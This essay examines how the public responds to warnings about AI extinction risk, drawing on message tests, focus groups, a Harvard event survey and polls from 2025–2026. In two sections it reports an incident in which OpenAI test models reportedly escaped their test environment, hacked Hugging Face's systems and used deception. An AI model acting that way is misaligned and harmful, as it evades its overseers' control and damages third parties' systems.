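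The message about jobs came first in the American survey but had a middling score in the British trial. The countries may differ. Another possible explanation comes from Seismic's focus groups, where people who cared a lot about AI and jobs rarely connected the threat to political action, because they often thought it was up to them to retrain or protect their position. Someone who thinks this way could choose the message about jobs and still not write to a representative.

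Anger was the only emotion that predicted action in the British trial. In the Oxford dissertation on AI warnings, the most frightening article raised readers' estimate of the danger the most. If both results hold, a warning could frighten people into believing it without getting them to act. However, anger may have predicted action only because people who were already politically active were quicker to get angry.

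### Death, doubling and distance

Trippenbach and colleagues argue that warnings of extinction fail because people avoid reminders of death, underestimate exponential growth, and struggle to engage with dangers unconnected to their own experience. They acknowledge that they infer this from research on other subjects and have no direct experimental evidence about AI.

The argument about death relies on terror management theory, which holds that people who are reminded of their mortality defend their self-esteem and their existing view of the world more strongly. Trippenbach and colleagues infer that most people will dismiss a message such as "if anyone builds it, everyone dies". Hundreds of experiments have reported such effects, but journals are more likely to publish successes than failures, and later attempts to repeat the work have often failed. In one classic experiment, Americans who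 had written about their own death more strongly preferred an author who praised the United States to one who criticised it. Many Labs 4, a replication project published in 2022, repeated the experiment at more than a dozen sites and did not reproduce the result, even at sites that followed the original researchers' advice. Defenders of the theory replied that some sites had tested too few people.

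Even if the theory is right, those experiments measured how people treat critics of their country, not whether they accept a warning about something that might kill them. The ranking of the themes does not fit the explanation well either, since weapons of mass destruction remind people of death, yet that theme did better than inequality. Thinking about death also didn't stop participants in Seismic's focus groups from engaging with the subject. When they talked about children, they repeatedly brought up Sewell Setzer and Adam Raine, teenagers whose suicides the press had linked to chatbots.

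*The Day After*, a 1983 film about nuclear war, is another difficulty for the idea that people avoid thinking about death. It raised public concern by showing mass death in detail, and Trippenbach and colleagues themselves cite it as a success. They reply that nuclear war was not remote from people's experience, since schoolchildren had seen pictures of Hiroshima and millions of adults remembered bombed cities. If they are right, people will face a threat of mass death that they can picture, so the explanation depends on experience and the avoidance of death adds little.

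Exponential growth is growth by repeated multiplication, and people consistently underestimate it. If an AI ability doubles every four months, it will be eight times as great after one year and 512 times as great after three. Someone who expects each year to add as much as the first will predict that it will be only 22 times as great after three years, and may find a forecast of superintelligence within a few years absurd. However, this is a reason for disbelief, and the MaxDiff survey did not measure disbelief. A sentence about extinction also need not mention a growth rate. Researchers could test the explanation by checking whether people who are better at judging exponential growth find the extinction messages more compelling.

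The lack of personal experience is the explanation that best fits the ranking, since most people can imagine losing a job or worrying about a child. Trippenbach and colleagues rely on the self-reference effect, but that finding is mainly about memory. People remember information better when they connect it with themselves. The results also suggest that the connection does not have to be personal. People without children ranked the messages about children second, and people aged 65 and over, many of whom have presumably retired, were among the most responsive to the job messages. They may have been thinking of their children and grandchildren, whom extinction would kill too. The LessWrong post suggests that total extinction leaves a listener with no survivor to root for and no community to protect.

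A familiar comparison might make up for some of the missing experience. In a pilot study, Noah Wilson had people read a three-minute article on superintelligence. It used an analogy from the researcher Ajeya Cotra, in which a child who has inherited a company must hire an adult to run it and cannot easily tell which candidates are honest. Afterwards, 52% said they had become moderately or much more concerned about catastrophic risks from AI, and 56% said they had become moderately or much more supportive of federal regulation. These figures are probably too high, because people who have just read a persuasive article may exaggerate how much it changed their minds. But they give some reason to think that extinction did badly in the MaxDiff survey partly because a brief message leaves no room to explain how it could happen.

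### Company heads and a real incident

Engagious, a consultancy that refines political and business messages, tested a much longer argument in 2026. Its *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes two rounds of focus groups, on 28 and 29 July and on 13 and 20 August, with conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women. In a dial test, participants listen and turn a dial to show how they feel about each passage. The script argued for safety rules. Engagious planned it to begin with people's present worries about AI, use the trust this earned to introduce catastrophic risks, and end with regulation.

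In the first round, Engagious told participants to worry about catastrophe because Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run the companies that make the technology, had warned of it. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. Before the second round, Engagious replaced this part of the script with an account of the Hugging Face incident, in which an OpenAI model escaped its test environment, hacked others and used deception. Most participants had not heard of the incident, and many were horrified. Engagious reports a "sizable persuasive effect" and says that dangers which had sounded like conjecture in July now seemed plausible.

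This result fits the research on source credibility. An appeal to what company heads believe works only on listeners who trust them, but listeners can judge an incident for themselves. In the AI Impacts poll, too, the argument from expert opinion was the least effective at raising estimates of the risk. But the groups cannot show whether conservatives disliked appeals to authority in general or these three men in particular. The script named all three together, so one unpopular name might have weakened the argument. A version citing a university researcher or an employee who had resigned might have done better.

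Engagious also changed other parts of the script, so we cannot tell whether the incident alone made the difference. The first version claimed that AI makes people dumber, which did not convince people who used AI and did not feel dumber. The second said that AI is dehumanising, which worked much better. It also admitted that the danger sounded like science fiction and Hollywood. Either change could have made participants more receptive to what followed. Engagious did not assign participants at random to the two scripts, so the August groups may also have been easier to persuade from the start. It does not report the number of participants or give figures for the size of the effect.

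Engagious does not say who commissioned the groups. According to its *Swing Voter Project* page, it helps companies and government leaders find out what "connects best" with an audience, so a client may well have wanted a persuasive script. Engagious also tested an opposing script that promised great advances in health, food production and the economy, but participants did not believe many of its claims. A stronger opposing script, perhaps about competition with China, might have been a harder test. Some of the conservative men already worried that China would not restrain itself if the United States did, although most of them supported a binding international agreement.

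Participants in the first round supported all six policies in the script, including government testing of AI systems, mandatory reporting of dangerous incidents and a "kill switch" for crises, whether or not they worried about catastrophe. A campaign for such rules may therefore not need to convince people that AI could kill them, and support for the rules is poor evidence that the campaign has convinced them of this. Conservatives preferred these specific measures to "more regulation" in general, while some liberals doubted that the government would enforce them competently.

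### Starting with jobs and children

Both groups recommend starting with present harms. Engagious wants this to lead listeners to accept the warning about catastrophic risk. Trippenbach and colleagues mainly want public anger about jobs and children to produce laws that would also reduce catastrophic risk, such as safety tests before release, independent audits, legal liability and protection for whistleblowers. Their plan could work even if most supporters never believed in the catastrophic risk.

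Engagious's groups are only weak evidence for starting with present harms, because no group heard about catastrophe first. The July script was already meant to build on present worries, and conservatives still rejected its warning. If anything made the warning believable, it was more likely the incident than the order. Google searches are slight further evidence for starting with present harms. In August 2025, searches for "AI extinction" rose alongside a much larger rise in searches for "AI suicide" that followed news of Adam Raine's death, and Trippenbach and colleagues treat the two as connected. Some people who read about the suicide may have gone on to wonder about extinction, but we can't tell from search totals whether the same people made both searches.

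It is also uncertain whether laws about present harms would cover catastrophic ones. The LessWrong post gives the example of Molly Russell, a British girl whose death a coroner linked partly to online content. Her father's campaign helped lead to the Online Safety Act, a much broader law than the case seemed to call for, which ministers have since extended. The post calls the overlap between such laws and the control of advanced AI the least proven part of its argument. Trippenbach and colleagues also warn that campaigns could get no further than parental controls or age limits for chatbots. As of June 2025, campaigns against particular harms, such as facial recognition, had stayed "disparate and localized", according to a Waging Nonviolence article from Social Change Lab (2025).

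Campaigns about local harms can attract people. The LessWrong post compares a London protest in February 2026 by PauseAI, a group that campaigns on extinction, with a petition against a data centre in a small Pennsylvania town. About 300 people came to the protest, PauseAI's largest, while more than 1,800 signed the petition, and the project was abandoned. Signing a petition takes less effort than marching, so the comparison overstates the petition's relative appeal. The people who signed also had a particular building to oppose and local officials who could stop it, advantages that a campaign about superintelligence can't gain by changing its wording.

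Campaigning successfully on one kind of harm can also divert attention from the other. Toscano and Stone found that 76% of voters wanted employers to report layoffs caused by AI. Such a law might help workers but would do nothing to keep an AI under human control. Residents who object to a data centre's noise and water use may be satisfied if the company builds it in another state. Liability for harm to children could make companies more careful in general, but the threat of a lawsuit is a weaker deterrent when nobody would survive the harm to sue. The canvasser for Alex Bores expected a similar split over a complete halt to AI.

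Listeners who hear about jobs first may also reinterpret a warning about loss of control as one about employers. Engagious's script gave them some opportunity to do so, because its list of future problems included both people using AI to gain control over others and AI becoming a threat by itself. A listener could accept the first, ignore the second, and still turn the dial up. Campaigners who care mostly about extinction also risk their credibility if they talk only about jobs, because an audience that later discovers their main concern may feel tricked.

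Participants' comments in the second round suggest that many had understood the warning to be about machines. After hearing about the Hugging Face incident, they brought up *2001: A Space Odyssey*, *Terminator* and *Maximum Overdrive*, in all of which machines turn on people. The script's mention of Hollywood probably prompted some of this, but people who had taken the warning to be about employers would have been less likely to think of those films.

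## Changes in opinion after talks, incidents and resignations

Message tests show which warnings people prefer, but someone can prefer a warning without changing their mind about AI. To measure changes in opinion, researchers question people before and after they hear a talk, read an article or watch a video. Pollsters also asked some questions both before and after the security incidents of summer 2026 and the warnings that September, which allows a rough comparison on a national scale.

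### A book event at Harvard

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) compared an audience's opinions before and after an event at Harvard University on 11 March 2026. Nate Soares spoke for about 13 minutes about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book he wrote with Yudkowsky. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him for about 35 minutes and raised objections he had collected beforehand. One was that language models learn from human writing and so may understand human goals better than earlier kinds of AI did. The audience asked questions for the last 13 minutes. Soares and Kestin were also the study's researchers.

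About 180 people attended, and 89 of them completed both surveys. They chose one of seven ranges for the probability that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. They answered on the assumption that nobody outside the companies did much to hold back development. The median answer moved from the 40–60% range to the 60–80% range, which Kestin and Soares treat as a rise from 50% to 70%. This makes the change look larger than it was, because the median can jump a whole range when a few people near the middle change their answers. The average rose from 50.5% to 56.9%, and 61% of respondents gave the same answer both times.

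People who had heard little about the subject moved most.

| Heard or read about the arguments before | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

The newcomers had not started with reliably lower estimates than the others, so they did not just have more room to move up. More likely, the arguments were new to them, while people who already knew the arguments had taken them into account. That would suggest listeners were responding to the reasons and not just to a confident speaker. But Kestin and Soares asked about familiarity only after the event, and someone who had just changed their mind may have concluded that they had known little before. The result for experts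 comes from ten self-described experts, of whom two lowered their estimates and eight kept theirs the same.

The newcomers also became more certain of their estimates, by 0.8 points on a five-point scale. Kestin and Soares interpret this as greater clarity, but one would also expect people to become more certain after an hour in which the main speaker argued for one side, whether or not he was right.

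The audience was far from typical. Before Soares spoke, 93% already agreed with the Center for AI Safety's statement on extinction, compared with 59% of US adults in a 2023 estimate by Rethink Priorities. AI researchers gave a median of 5% in 2023 when they answered a similar question about extinction that did not include the assumption about unhindered companies. People who dismiss such warnings because of the topic or the speaker are unlikely to spend an evening at a talk with this title, so the study can hardly test for this kind of early judgement. Another 40 people answered only the first survey, and some of them may have left because they were not persuaded.

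### Articles and videos

The Existential Risk Observatory, which wants the public to know more about existential risks, had used the same design in 2023 on people who had not chosen to hear about AI. Its *Paper Summary* describes ten surveys of 50 people each, all American or Dutch residents recruited through Prolific. Each participant read an article or watched a video, such as a CNN report on Stephen Hawking's fear that AI could end humanity. Participants' average estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction within a century rose from 13.5% to 20.3%.

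Videos raised the estimate by 4.8 percentage points more than articles did. However, there were only two English-language videos, featuring Hawking and Elon Musk, so the difference may come from the speakers' fame rather than the format.

Participants also listed the events they thought most likely to cause extinction. After watching a video about AI, 40% on average either moved AI up their list or added it. This is weaker evidence than the change in the estimates, because people who have just watched such a video are likely to think of AI when they write a list. The Observatory also counted people who moved AI down their list as showing no effect, so they did not reduce the total. Some people do react against an argument, like the 15% who lowered their estimates in the AI Impacts poll.

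### Why people might answer to please

In both studies, people answered a question, heard a case for one answer, and then answered the question again. Most could guess which answer the organisers hoped for, and some may have raised their estimates to be polite or because they thought a good participant would have learned something. Psychologists call such hints about the expected answer "demand characteristics". The Harvard survey was anonymous, which protects people from embarrassment but doesn't stop them from wanting to be helpful. The studies could also have understated changes in opinion, since some people repeat their first answer to look consistent.

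A comparison group that heard a talk on gardening would show whether answering twice changes people's estimates, but it would not rule out people adjusting their answers to please the organisers, because a talk on gardening gives no hint about which estimate of extinction the organisers want. A better test would use an event with more applicants than seats. The organisers could allocate the seats by lottery, and an unconnected polling firm could question winners and losers a month later, with the questions on AI hidden among others. If the winners were more worried than the losers, politeness towards the speaker would be an unlikely explanation.

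The delay would also show whether the change lasts. The Observatory did not measure this but cites earlier research in which about half of such effects persisted. If the same happened here, the 6.8-point rise would shrink to about 3.4 points.

### The incidents and resignations of 2026

Opinions can change after real events, which don't involve a researcher hoping for a particular answer. *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup* (Fatimah, 2026) reports that on 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. In Engagious's focus groups that August, participants were more willing to believe in catastrophic risks after they were given an account of the incident.

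Seven weeks later, on 8 September, the researcher Jacob Coxon announced on X that he was leaving Anthropic, after three years at Anthropic and OpenAI. He wrote that the two companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development* (Huamani, 2026), an Associated Press report, connects his warning with both companies' disclosures that summer. Coxon insisted that the fears of people who build AI were "not a marketing stunt", as *Anthropic Researcher Warns AI ‘Could Kill Us All Within a Decade’* (Williamson, 2026) reports. He left two months before his shares vested, according to Axios' *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company* (2026), which makes his resignation a costlier signal of sincerity than a speech.

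Some of Coxon's colleagues supported him publicly. Evan Hubinger, who leads a team at Anthropic that studies how to keep AI under control, put the chance of extinction within a decade above 10% and said the company had no concrete plan for controlling superintelligent systems. Joe Benton, another Anthropic safety researcher, called Coxon's account "broadly accurate". Within about two days, the Republican senator Ted Cruz called the risk "scary as hell" and a former British Treasury minister asked for an international treaty.

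Other insiders had said similar things to much smaller audiences. *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) compares view counts on X. Jan Leike's resignation from OpenAI in May 2024 drew 6.1 million views. Mrinank Sharma, who left Anthropic in February 2026 with the warning that "the world is in peril", drew about 1 million in two days. Coxon drew more than 100 million within days. A view means only that the post appeared on a screen, and one person can account for several, so these figures show how widely the warnings spread but not how many people believed them.

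Lichtenberg's main explanation is that anger about data centres had already made the audience receptive. In a Reuters/Ipsos survey shortly before Coxon's post, 64% of people thought building data centres rapidly was not a good thing, and 77% worried about rising electricity prices. If he is right, a complaint about electricity bills made many people more willing to listen to a warning about extinction.

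The timing fits this explanation only loosely. In the polls Lichtenberg cites, opposition to data centres became a majority in February and March, and Quinnipiac University found in March that 65% of Americans opposed one in their own community. Most of the anger had therefore developed within weeks of Sharma's resignation, yet Coxon's post reached about a hundred times as many screens. The July disclosures, which came between the two posts, are at least as plausible a cause. People who dislike data centres could also have shared Coxon's post without expecting humans to lose control of AI. Among the opponents Quinnipiac questioned, 72% mentioned electricity costs and 64% water use, and people with those complaints may welcome any bad news about AI companies.

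Lichtenberg also considers a less flattering explanation, which Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein call an availability cascade. People find a claim more plausible when they encounter it often, so they repeat it, and others then encounter it more often too. A true warning can spread this way as easily as a false one.

People can also copy each other for good reasons, in what economists call an information cascade. Suppose, with invented numbers, that readers start at even odds on whether a warning is right, and that each reader's own evidence points the right way two times in three. The first two readers endorse the warning. If people follow their own evidence when the odds are even, a third reader can infer that both had evidence for the warning, which makes the odds 2 × 2 = 4 to 1 in its favour. Even if the third reader's own evidence points against it, the odds fall only to 2 to 1, so the third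 reader endorses it. Every later reader is in the same position, so a million endorsements carry no more information than the first two. The support of Coxon's colleagues is better evidence than the number of views, because they know the company from the inside, though people who work together may share mistakes.

### Polls before and after

A pollster has to repeat a question in the same words to show that opinion changed. Quinnipiac asked in March and September 2026 whether AI would do more harm than good in people's day-to-day lives. In March, 55% answered "more harm", compared with 53% in September, and 34% answered "more good" both times.

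The March poll had a margin of error of 3.3 percentage points. If September's was about the same, the margin for the difference between the polls is √(3.3² + 3.3²), or about 4.7 points. The two-point fall is well within that margin. The true change probably lies between a fall of about 7 points and a rise of about 3, so the summer's incidents and September's warnings together are unlikely to have raised this measure by more than about 3 points.

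The question was about day-to-day life, so the result doesn't rule out an effect of the warnings on belief in catastrophe. The better-known September result, that 73% of Americans were concerned about a threat to human survival, is more relevant, but Quinnipiac's summary of the March poll has no matching result. In March, 80% were concerned about AI in general. Comparing the two figures could suggest that concern had fallen, but Quinnipiac had asked about different things.

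Several other measures worsened before July. Quinnipiac's figure for "more harm" was 44% in April 2025 and rose by 11 points in the year before the incidents, far more than sampling error would explain. Gallup found that the share of adults under 30 who thought AI did more harm than good rose from 36% in 2025 to 47% in 2026. In a survey that ended on 2 April, YouGov (2026) found that 41% of employed Americans expected AI to reduce jobs in their industry, up from 31% in June 2025. Anyone who compared September 2026 with the previous year could easily attribute a change to the incidents and resignations when most of it came before them.

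In Britain, YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* reported growing worry in the week after the September warnings. Worry about AI's "impact" can mean worry about work or privacy as well as survival. In December 2025, YouGov had found that 75% of Britons were concerned that AI could eventually threaten humanity, including 29% who were very concerned. Because so many people were already concerned, any effect of the warnings might appear mainly as a shift from "somewhat" to "very" concerned. With samples of about 1,300, like December's, a change between two surveys has to exceed roughly four points to be distinguishable from sampling error.

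An earlier British result shows why the choice of question matters. When YouGov asked people to pick up to three likely causes of human extinction, the share who picked AI rose from 7% in February 2022 to 17% in 2023, around the time of the Center for AI Safety's statement. That rise is much larger than sampling error, but people were no more likely than the year before to expect an extinction event in their lifetime.

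Two other American polls from September 2026 measured opinion only after the warnings. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) found that most Americans worry that AI models will act on their own to harm people, and that they want companies to slow development but not stop it. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reports a Politico poll in which 17% thought it "almost certain" that advanced AI could destroy humanity, 20% called the risk significant and 26% called it moderate.

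Even a clear change in opinion between March and September would not show what caused it. In those six months, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed their incidents, employees signed a letter, Coxon resigned, company heads called for a slowdown, and journalists covered all of it, while the dispute over data centres continued and an election approached. The events also depended on each other. Coxon's post might have drawn little notice without the incidents, and many people learned of the incidents only because the resignation revived interest in them. Everyone in the country could hear about these events, so there is no unexposed group for comparison. Comparing people who followed the news closely with those who didn't would be a poor substitute, because the two groups probably differed beforehand.

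Some surveys could narrow the possibilities. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* describes a survey of 5,154 adults that ran from 5 July to 1 August. OpenAI made its disclosure on 21 July, so researchers could compare answers from before and after that date, if they allowed for the possibility that early respondents differ from late ones. Annenberg finished its second round of interviews on 19 July, before the disclosure. If it questioned the same people again, it could measure how each person's opinions had changed, but it still could not separate the effects of the incidents from those of the resignations.

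### Democrats and Republicans

On 14 September, President Trump called fears of AI destroying humanity a "hoax", according to the Associated Press. Such a statement can be a party cue, a signal from a leading politician about what his supporters should think. People who follow it would judge the warning by who rejects it, before weighing the reasons. In 2025, Dror Walter had said that AI was not yet a partisan issue.

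The parties did differ after Trump's remark. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reports a poll of 18–21 September in which 53% of Democrats, 45% of independents and 29% of Republicans called the risks of AI very serious. But Quinnipiac had found a similar gap in March, when it asked how concerned people were about AI. The table adds two questions about the end of humanity, one from a YouGov survey in early 2026 and one from the Politico poll, which compared 2024 voters for Kamala Harris and Trump.

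| Opinion | When | Democrats or Harris voters | Republicans or Trump voters | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very concerned about AI | March | 49% | 28% | 21 points |
| The risks of AI are very serious | 18–21 September | 53% | 29% | 24 points |
| Concerned that "a technology" will end the human race | Early 2026 | 46% | 37% | 9 points |
| At least a moderate risk that AI will destroy humanity | 13–15 September | 70% | 60% | 10 points |

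Because the question wording differs, percentages can't be compared across rows, and the gaps between the parties can be compared only roughly. Still, there is no sign in those gaps that Trump's remark split the parties. A typical poll includes only a few hundred supporters of each party, so an effect of several points could go unnoticed. The Politico poll also began the day before he spoke, and some people answered it without having heard him.

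The division seems to have developed earlier. In 2023, 42% of liberals and 45% of conservatives were worried that AI might end humanity. By September 2026, the figures were 61% and 44%, according to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*. In a poll of ordinary size, sampling error could explain the one-point change among conservatives but not the 19-point rise among liberals. Rutgers found that between late 2024 and the summer of 2026, general confidence in AI fell from 56% to 44% among Democrats and rose from 45% to 56% among Republicans.

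These two trends only partly fit the affect heuristic. The side that lost confidence in AI also became more worried that AI would end humanity, as expected if a bad feeling about a technology makes it seem more dangerous. But although Republicans gained confidence, conservatives did not become less worried. Perhaps news about AI's abilities frightened everyone, while growing goodwill towards the industry offset the fear among conservatives. This cannot be confirmed from the figures, which cover different years and compare groups instead of following individuals.

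Republican voters also heard conflicting messages. Trump called the fears a hoax, while Cruz called the risk frightening and Musk, a prominent ally of the right, wanted development to slow down. In the Politico poll, 44% of Trump voters preferred to pause AI development because today's AI is "good enough". An experimenter could separate these influences by randomly assigning Republicans to see the same warning with Trump's remark, Cruz's remark or neither.

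### Whether concern lasts

Before the incidents, Kobe Yank-Jacobs of The Argument worried that it would take a crisis to make voters treat AI as a major issue. When The Argument asked voters that June, only 6% placed it among their top two issues. By the end of September, 71% of Americans preferred candidates who support stricter safeguards on AI, according to Quinnipiac University's *Generic Ballot For Control Of U.S. House* (2026). Voters can prefer such a candidate and still choose mainly on the economy, so this result doesn't measure how important AI is to their vote. Repeating The Argument's question would show whether more voters now place AI in their top two.

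Concern faded after the first large wave of warnings. In April 2023, YouGov (2023) found 46% of US adults very or somewhat concerned that AI would end the human race. The Center for AI Safety published its statement the next month, but a smaller YouGov (2023) survey in November put the figure at 43%. MarketingProfs' *How Concerned Are Americans About AI?* reports 36% at the end of 2024. The ten-point fall from the first of these surveys to the last was real, since a difference of about three points would exceed sampling error for surveys of these sizes. Concern then rose from 37% to 43% between March and June 2025, which is a reason not to attribute every later rise to the latest incident.

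Heavy coverage may also fail to change what people first associate with AI. During the British government's AI Safety Summit in November 2023, YouGov's *Public attitudes on artificial intelligence tend to be neutral to pessimistic* found that 18% of Britons thought first of humanity's survival when AI came up, while 50% thought first of everyday life, including jobs. The figures were essentially the same as when YouGov had last asked, despite months of warnings in between.

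No poll since September 2026 appears to have repeated that month's questions about human survival, so it is too early to tell whether concern is fading again. The closest evidence is YouGov's *Britons are concerned about AI*, which reported in late October that people's concerns centred on privacy and trust, and that half of Britons used AI every week. Neither finding shows that concern about survival has faded, because people who use AI every week may still worry about superintelligence, and privacy could have ranked above survival even at the height of the September coverage.
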